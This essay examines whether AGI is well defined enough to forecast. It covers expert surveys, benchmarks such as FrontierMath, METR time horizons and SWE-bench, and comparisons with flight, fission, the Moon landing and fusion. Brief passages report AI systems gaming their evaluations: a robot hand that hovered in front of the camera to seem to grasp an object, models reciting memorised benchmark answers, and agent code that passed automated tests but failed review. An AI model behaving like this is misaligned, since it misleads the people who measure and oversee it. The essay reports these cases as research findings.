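The last column matters for the argument from brains. A brain shows only that one brain's abilities are possible, and nobody is an excellent lawyer, programmer, accountant and translator all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues give the only definition that an ordinary educated person already meets. For the others, the nearest existing instance is a large organisation of people with different training. That is still good evidence that the abilities are physically possible. And if engineers could build the equal of one educated adult, they could presumably copy it and train the copies for different jobs. But this is a further step in the argument, and the existence of brains doesn't show that engineers could make the copies cheap enough.

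Some critics think the concept of AGI is too flawed to fix. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls AGI "something of a Rorschach test" and cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who has questioned whether the term still means anything. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since even human intelligence is highly specialised. The "no free lunch" theorems, which Guerzhoy discusses in his reply to the Ingenia theorem, give this view some support. They imply that no learning method is better than every other on arbitrary problems, so we should not expect a machine to be good at everything.

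However, this is an objection to the word "general", and most of the definitions above would work without it. They compare machines with people at tasks that people do, and the comparison still holds if people are specialists too. Mitchell's complaint is harder to answer. Some people say that AGI arrived years ago and others that it is still far off, even when they agree about everything the machines do. No experiment will settle the disagreement, because they mean different things by the term. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks "we got AGI when we started to have language". Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term early, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet.

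### How wording changes expert forecasts

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, using two descriptions of what sounds like the same event. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which is achieved when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

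The most recent large edition as of early 2026 surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. In the 2022 edition, the dates were about 2060 and 2164. In 2016, the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061, and *2022 AI expert survey results* describes that year's estimates for full automation as "strikingly later". AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the 2047 and 2116 dates are not much use as forecasts, but the 69-year gap between them still needs explaining.

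*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap partly to deployment, on the grounds that full automation requires that businesses use the machines as well as that someone can build them. The question's wording doesn't support this, since it requires only that the machines *could* be built. The gap also seems to be the wrong way round. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Full automation should then become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence.

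Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of an actual surgeon or teacher and everything that could go wrong, while "every task" makes them think of the tasks researchers already give to computers. Whatever the reason, experts gave very different dates for two targets that are almost the same on paper, which is a worse problem than a disagreement about definitions. Other changes in wording matter less, though asking for the probability by a given year, instead of the year for a given probability, can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

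AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the answers to both questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if the questions are equivalent. But readers will probably attribute the whole 55-year range to uncertainty about AI, when part of it comes from the difference in wording between the two questions.

A more careful definition helps, but readers may still be given a different one. In April and May 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40%. The institute's summary gives the detailed definition, with its 90th-percentile professional and cost limit, but a footnote defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top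 human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no mention of cost.

The target also seems to have shifted between two accounts of a survey of forecasters about AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and describes it as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, "seemingly including robotics". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, apparently describing the same survey, also gives a median of 2030, but for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Here the shift makes the forecast too cautious, since people who expect machines to do every task by 2030 should expect them to do the cognitive ones at least as soon.

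Some forecasters now avoid the term "AGI". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead forecast a "Superhuman AI Researcher". Roughly, this exists once an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them expect it in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. This target is much clearer than "AGI", although no company will ever face exactly that choice. It is also narrower, so a further argument is needed to get from automated AI research to machines that can do every job.

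### Pointing at people

Defenders of the everyday argument can reply that nobody needs to define AGI in words, because one can point at people and say "a machine that can do what they do". Von Neumann made a similar suggestion, that a real object might be the simplest description of itself. From 1889 until 1960 the metre was defined this way, as the length of a particular metal bar near Paris, and the definition served science and industry well.

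But scientists had agreed which property of the bar mattered. The metre was the distance between two marks on it at the temperature of melting ice. They also had ways of comparing other lengths with it. Pointing at people leaves open which people, which of their abilities, how long the machine may practise and how much it may cost. The rival definitions are different answers to these questions, so pointing doesn't remove the disagreement.

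Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ, but a machine that equalled the best person at every task, including physical work, and cost less than the people it replaced would satisfy nearly all of them. This upper limit is a clear enough target for most purposes. It is also by far the hardest to reach, so a forecaster can't use the probability that a machine will pass a battery of tests as the probability that this one will be built.

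Another reply is that people have reached vague goals before. "Flight" could mean a hop, a glide or a balloon trip, and the vagueness led to a dispute over credit. Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, built an aeroplane that fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The Smithsonian later exhibited it as the first aeroplane *capable* of carrying a person in sustained flight, and withdrew the claim only in 1942. But aircraft kept improving until they satisfied every meaning of the word, so nobody doubts that people have learned to fly, even though the date and the credit remained in dispute.

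AGI could go the same way, and this is probably the best answer to anyone who thinks a vague goal can't be reached. But the example of flight is much weaker as evidence that AGI will be reached. People remember flight because it worked, while the alchemists' search for an elixir of life was equally vague and came to nothing. Flight also had a clear physical requirement. "Flying is flying when it comes to aerodynamics," as Alpcan and colleagues put it, and under any definition an aeroplane needs enough lift to balance its weight, which engineers can measure in a wind tunnel.

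Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter have tried to supply such a quantity for intelligence. They score an agent $\pi$ by how well it does across all computable environments $\mu$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

Here $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. This definition is precise, but it doesn't help engineers the way wind tunnels did. No program can compute $K$ in general, and its value depends on the choice of programming language. Bennett notes that a suitable choice can make any software agent optimal. So a target can be exact without being well specified in the practical sense, which is that people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether somebody had reached it.

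### Proofs of impossibility need a definition too

Vagueness is at least as much of a problem for people who think they can prove that AGI will never exist. The Ingenia theorem has no precise definition of human-like behaviour, and Guerzhoy argues that any repaired proof would need one. An engineer can work without such a definition because she can build something and see what it does.

Sceptics can also shift between meanings of AGI, but in the opposite direction from enthusiasts. They show that a strong kind of AGI is out of reach and then stop expecting the weaker kinds too. Landgrebe and Smith's best arguments are against an exact model of a human being, but many people who talk about AGI would be satisfied with a machine that does most office work.

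The invented probabilities show how little one kind of failure may imply about the other. Suppose somebody proved that Full AGI cannot arrive by 2040. The chance of Remote AGI without Full AGI was 50% minus 15%, or 35%, and the chance of no Full AGI was 85%. The forecast for Remote AGI should then be

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 0.41.$$

The forecast falls from 50% to 41%, which is a significant drop but far from a refutation. The proof might also contain reasons that apply to Remote AGI, in which case the forecast should fall further.

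### Learning without a description

The strongest reply to the demand for a description is that machine learning has made one unnecessary. Nobody can write a rule that identifies photographs of cats from the brightness of their pixels, but a program can adjust itself until it agrees with labels that people have given the photographs. Von Neumann worried that a description of sight might be as complicated as the brain's wiring. That turned out to matter less than it seemed, because engineers let the network learn its own wiring.

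They still need some way to tell the program how well it is doing. Bennett makes this explicit by writing the success of an AI system as

$$f_3(f_2(f_1)),$$

where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and $f_3$ is the environment, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The developer is part of $f_3$, since a person who builds a system for some purpose decides whether it has served that purpose. Learning from examples does away with the description of *how* to succeed. It doesn't do away with $f_3$.

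The verdict can be quite informal. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a movement for which it is hard to write a formula. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. From these choices a second program learned to give each clip a score $r$, on the assumption that the person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

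$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the person should choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised to raise its score. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. So a person's ability to recognise the target can be a usable specification, provided that they recognise it reliably. In related work, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

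The signal doesn't have to measure the target itself, either. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet general intelligence appeared. Companies begin training language models by having them predict the next word of a text. That signal is exact, and the models also learn to do things that nobody directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. If he is right, the vagueness of "AGI" hardly matters to engineers, because they can aim at something precise and get AGI as a by-product.

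That is a conjecture about how far abilities spread from one task to others, and people can reasonably doubt it. Where an ability doesn't come as a by-product, engineers need a training signal for the ability itself, and some signals are much easier to get. A proof checker can check a program's formal proof within seconds, but finding out whether a program chose scientific questions worth twenty years of work may take twenty years.

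## Have capabilities with clear tests arrived sooner than loosely defined ones?

If engineers need a training signal, AI should advance fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer. The main reason is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program attempts a task many times and adjusts itself to make success more likely. A company can run a vast number of attempts if another program checks them, but not if judging each one takes years.

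The prediction that capabilities with clear tests would arrive sooner could have turned out false. If models had a single general ability that improved as a whole, they would have got better at planning research about as fast as they got better at proofs.

### Mathematics and software

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess and can be checked by a program. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier system had solved, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between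 the best models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, so Tier 4, which took 14 months, saturated quickly even for an AI benchmark.

For software, the best-known measure is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

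1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. A model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.

The curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply the chance falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

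*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) put the longest task horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes about five doublings, or one every four months, which is close to the 3.6-month estimate even though the tasks changed.

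The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Such an error is plausible because few people have done the longest tasks. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the suite it introduced in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates too.

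Multiplying the horizon by a given factor also isn't equally hard at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but all the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes.

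### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith object that benchmark scores may be weak evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real software projects. A model has to repair the code, and it succeeds if the code passes the project's own tests. The best models scored close to 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked.

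In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on this subset. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, probably because these were public and had ended up in the training data.

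Tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, included private code to make memorising harder. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder. They see the episode as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

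They also accept that a faulty benchmark can't establish an ability but doesn't show that it is missing. They are right, so the case for AI's abilities needs another kind of evidence.

Computer-checked proofs give mathematics a clear test. In the programming language Lean, each step of a proof must follow by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps, and a small program checks every step. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof. There was no published answer to memorise, and the Lean check meant that an invalid argument could not have passed merely by sounding convincing. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but this is a far smaller job than checking the proof.

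Leaked answers therefore can't explain AI's best results in mathematics, though they may still inflate particular software scores.

### AI that helps to build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

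The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the released models alone could show a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but points out that Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that explanation.

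METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in computing power is not the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Outsiders can partly check the benchmark trend, but they mostly have to rely on METR's judgement about the role of AI.

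If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If only the second part accelerates, it has to go perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

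$$\text{rate of discovery} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing power for experiments}}.$$

Making discoveries two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally, which nobody has established.

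AI research is a loosely defined task, because somebody has to decide which ideas are worth testing. But much of the work is writing code and running experiments, so a system that is good at well-specified tasks can speed up research without being able to take it over. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

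### Work that people have to judge

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) describes the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People graded the models' work by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

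In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better at some other work. For example, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor. The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a problem for training as well as performance, because a company replacing slow human judges with a model needs one that can recognise good work.

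In a similar task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, models are improving at this kind of work too. The newest were graded "borderline above the bar" for designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

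Data from inside the AI companies show a large gap between benchmarks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. The corresponding estimates based on METR's time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

Some of this gap probably comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times people who are new to a project, and an employee who knows the code would finish sooner. The same work might count as two hours on METR's scale and 20 minutes on the company's. But this difference is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI finds its models weaker on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

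The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Whether code runs can be tested automatically, but people have to decide what is worth making and whether it is ready.

Simple arithmetic shows how the first two figures could fit together. Suppose that writing code is a share $c$ of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that the rest takes as long as before. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

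$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8}.$$

This equals 1.3 when $c$ is about 36%. Under these assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would still take just as long. The real causes may be different. For example, developers may be writing code they would not have bothered with before. Downloads are also a poor measure of quality, since people have limited time to try new software however good it is.

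### Why checkable tasks might be ahead

The prediction fits this evidence, but models might have learned to do checkable tasks sooner for other reasons, such as those tasks being shorter. Length is an unlikely explanation because, in the figures from OpenAI and Google, models struggle with everyday tasks that take a few minutes but complete some of METR's tasks that take a person more than a day.

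Another possible explanation is that companies have more training data for mathematics and code. But the internet is also full of philosophy, and models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Philosophy lacks a large supply of arguments with reliable marks, which is hard to produce because experts disagree about the marks. This makes the data explanation almost the same as the explanation from clear tests.

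The best comparison would keep the task the same and change only the scoring method. METR came close to this in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), which found that code from AI agents often passed all of a project's automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Because both methods scored the same code, the length of the task and the supply of training data can't explain the difference. But reviewers may also have had higher standards, since they care about documentation and readable code, which the automatic tests ignore. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of a vague standard from that of a demanding one.

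A clear test may also make little difference unless companies train on it. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. On the fourth, WeirdML, models try to solve unusual machine-learning problems and a computer scores the results. Epoch AI found no acceleration there, perhaps because the models had to work without external tools and companies had not focused on training them to do so. It had only about a year of data from before the newer "reasoning" models, so it could easily have missed a change.

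Some loosely defined abilities arrived before clearly tested ones. In 2023 GPT-4 could write a fluent essay on almost any subject, an ability with no clear test. Yet OpenAI's technical report gives its score on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school students, as 30 out of 150, which is less than the 37.5 a student would have received for leaving every answer blank. GPT-4's essay writing was a by-product of learning to predict the next word, a task that can be scored exactly. An ability's arrival therefore seems to depend on whether engineers have an exact signal that leads to it. A clear test of the ability is the most direct way to get such a signal, but not the only way.

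This gives forecasters a reason to treat fast progress in mathematics and coding as much better evidence that AI will soon pass a fixed set of tests than that it will soon do every office job. How long the second will take depends on whether judgement started lower but is improving as fast as the checkable skills, or is improving more slowly. If models can now handle 15-minute tasks that need judgement, and AGI requires tasks of a working month (about 167 hours), then the length of task they can handle must double a little over nine times. That would take less than three years at one doubling every 3.6 months, but more than nine years at one a year. Naam's data suggest the slower case, since the gap he finds between benchmarks and real work grew between June and October 2026. However, four months is a short period, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain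 difficult to establish.

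## How far do comparisons with flight, fission, the Moon landing and fusion hold?

Most of the data on AI's progress cover only a few years, so people who forecast AGI often look to older technologies for guidance. Moravec chose flight, while sceptics tend to choose nuclear fusion, which we know is possible because it powers the Sun, but which no one has used to power a city.

Either side can pick historical examples that support its view. A fairer method is to take several technologies and ask when people knew each was possible, what they still lacked, and how long they took to find it.

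### Flight

For centuries, inventors who hoped to fly like birds copied the wrong feature, the flapping wing. In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, sketched an aircraft with fixed wings to lift it, a separate mechanism to push it forward and a tail to steady it. Designers could then work on lift, propulsion and control one at a time. Cayley built gliders, but no engine of his day was light enough to keep one in the air.

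In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides and published tables of how much lift curved wings produce. He steered by swinging his body, and died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright later estimated that Lilienthal's five years of gliding had given him only about five hours of practice in the air.

Wilbur and Orville Wright gave control at least as much attention as lift. They designed wings that the pilot could twist so that one side lifted more than the other. By 1902 they had combined these with a movable rudder and a surface at the front that raised or lowered the nose.

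Their calculations of lift went badly at first. They used the formula

$$L = p\,S\,V^2\,C,$$

where $L$ is the lift, $S$ is the area of the wings, $V$ is the speed of the air and $C$ is a number from Lilienthal's tables that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant $p$, known as Smeaton's coefficient, dated from the eighteenth century. Its accepted value was 0.005, with the other quantities in pounds, feet and miles per hour. According to NASA, the Wrights' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. They had designed it to carry 250 pounds, pilot included, in a 15-mile-an-hour wind. From their flights they worked out that $p$ was closer to 0.0033, as NASA also explains. That correction lowers the expected lift to 165 pounds, which is still about twice what the glider produced, so something else was wrong too.

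In late 1901 the Wright brothers tested 38 model wings in a wind tunnel. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that, to their surprise, Lilienthal's tables were largely right, but the curve of his wings was inefficient. A better value for Smeaton's coefficient had already been available. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1901) discusses a figure of 0.003 that Chanute, an engineer and friend, had attributed to experiments in still air. The brothers changed the shape of their wings, built their own engine and propellers, and flew on 17 December 1903. The longest of that morning's four flights lasted 59 seconds, although Orville's telegram to his father, which opens *The Achievement of Flight*, gives 57.

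In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb made a careful case against the flying machine. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so larger machines are at a disadvantage. He concluded that the first successful flyer would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would require "some new metal or some new force".

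Newcomb's geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed. A machine twice the size weighs 8 times as much and must fly about 41% faster for its lift to equal its weight. This takes about 11 times the power. That was a serious difficulty, but petrol engines were becoming light enough to overcome it.

Newcomb accepted that a mechanical copy of a bird would fly if it weighed no more than the bird. But he pointed out that even the condor weighs much less than a man, so he thought birds proved only that small machines could fly. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew, he thought it quite likely that people would cross between continents by air in the twentieth century, in a passage that TodayInSci reproduces. But he expected them to need natural forces that had not yet been discovered. By 1911 a pilot had flown in stages from St. Louis to New York, and Scientific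 American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* cited Newcomb's claim that no combination of known substances, machines and forces would make long flights practicable. Newcomb was wrong mainly about what was missing, which was a set of accurate measurements and a way to steer.

### Fission

Nuclear power had no known precedent in nature. By the early 1930s physicists could split atoms by firing protons at them, and some of the splits released energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected useful power from this was talking "moonshine". According to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, he said this because speeding up the protons took much more energy than the atoms gave back. He was right about protons, and by one account he limited his remark to "the means at present at our disposal".

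Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and thought of neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it and nobody has to accelerate it. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two, each of these could split another atom, and so on. Starting from $N_0$ neutrons, the number after $n$ generations would be

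$$N = N_0\,k^n,$$

where $k$ is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another. If $k$ is 2, eighty generations turn one neutron into about 10^24, enough to split every atom in nearly half a kilogram of uranium. If $k$ is below one, the reaction dies out.

Szilard had a mechanism but no element that would make it work. He took out a secret patent, and his experiments with several elements failed. In December 1938 he told the British Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Early in 1939, teams in Paris and New York found that each split also released about two or more neutrons.

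Even then, the physicist Enrico Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work. His first response was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said it was a remote possibility, by which he meant 10%.

Fermi then measured how far he had to go. In 1941 his trial stack of uranium and graphite gave a $k$ of 0.87, which was 0.13 short of the 1 he needed. Purer materials made up the difference, and on 2 December 1942 his reactor in Chicago reached a $k$ just above 1. The first bomb exploded in July 1945. The work cost the United States about $2 billion, which it would hardly have spent so quickly in peacetime. Herbert Anderson, who had worked with Fermi, asked in *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction* how atomic energy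 would have developed without the war. His question matters because the war may explain the four years from discovery to reactor as much as the physics does.

Nuclear reactors had a natural existence proof, but engineers had been running them for thirty years before anyone found it. In 1972 French scientists discovered that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained chain reactions about two billion years ago.

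### The Moon landing

When President Kennedy proposed in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon and bring him back before the decade was out, the United States had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight. No living thing had travelled to another world. But the physics was settled, and engineers could calculate what the trip required. The main formula, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, is

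$$\Delta v = u \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1},$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed a rocket can gain, $u$ is the speed of its exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are its masses with full and empty tanks. Setting off for the Moon from the ground takes about 12.5 kilometres a second, including what gravity and air resistance use up. With an exhaust speed of 4.2 kilometres a second, the rocket has to weigh about 20 times as much full as empty, so fuel must make up about 95% of it. Dropping empty tanks on the way makes this manageable. The Saturn V rocket weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes to the Moon.

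Engineers still had a lot to learn, such as how to join two spacecraft in orbit and whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967. But the programme divided into steps, and it was clear when each was complete. Astronauts first docked two craft in 1966, orbited the Moon in December 1968 and landed on it on 20 July 1969. The programme cost about $25 billion, and at its peak NASA received more than 4% of federal spending.

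### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by combining light atoms, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen. It powers the Sun, and the United States proved that people could produce it too when it exploded a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The bomb used a fission explosion to heat its fuel, so it did not show that fusion could work in a power station.

Predictions of when controlled fusion would arrive have a poor record. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 British scientists claimed that their ZETA machine had produced fusion by heating its fuel, but they had to withdraw the claim. In 2006 the partners in ITER, a large international reactor in France, planned to switch it on in about ten years. A schedule announced in 2024 put the start of research in 2034 and full operation with fusion fuel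 in 2039.

Laser fusion also proved harder than predicted. In the early 1960s John Nuckolls of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used a pencil and a one-dimensional simulation to predict that about 1,000 joules of laser energy would be enough to ignite a pellet of fuel. Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, recounted this at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) and said the first success took two million joules. The laboratory had aimed to reach ignition by 2012 but did not do so until 5 December 2022, when its National Ignition Facility put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy out, a gain of 1.5.

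This gain ignores the energy that the laser wastes. As Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* points out, the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the shot returned about 1% of that. To run its own laser, a power plant needs

$$G \times \eta_{\text{laser}} \times \eta_{\text{heat}} > 1,$$

where $G$ is the gain and the other factors are the shares of energy that survive in the laser and in turning heat into electricity. The facility's laser is about 0.7% efficient. If a plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity, the gain would have to exceed 350. With a laser that was 10% efficient, a gain of 25 would be enough, so part of the problem is the choice of laser. A plant would also have to fire several times a second.

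The record is now much higher. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that a shot in April 2025 produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13. But a commercial laser reactor may be a long way off, as researchers told the American Physical Society in December 2022 that one was "decades away".

Most other projects use a magnetic field to hold the fuel, which is a hot gas of charged particles called a plasma. Physicists understand the nuclear reaction well, but plasma is hard to predict. In 1982 they found that a plasma suddenly keeps its heat much better once it receives enough power. Researchers in Lausanne only recently published the first reliable method of calculating how much power this takes (Lee, 2026, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*).

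A lack of money may explain some of the delay. In 1976 American planners estimated when different levels of spending would lead to a demonstration reactor. They concluded that the lowest level never would, and actual budgets later fell below it. Private investment has since increased. Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reports that company's latest funding round, from July. Writing for the same company, Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, acknowledges that only one machine has so far achieved net fusion energy, and expects the company's SPARC machine to be next. According to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), another company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, though nobody has yet built a fusion power plant.

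### Which features went with success?

| | Flight | Fission | Moon landing | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known existence proof | Birds | None until 1972 | None | The Sun; the 1952 bomb |
| Theory of how it works | Partial, with a wrong constant | Missing until 1938, then good | Settled | Good for the reaction, partial for plasma |
| Exact goal | Fairly exact | Yes: $k$ above one | Yes | Yes: more electricity out than in |
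| Measurable partial progress | Lift; length of glides | The value of $k$ | Each mission | Energy gain; heat retained |
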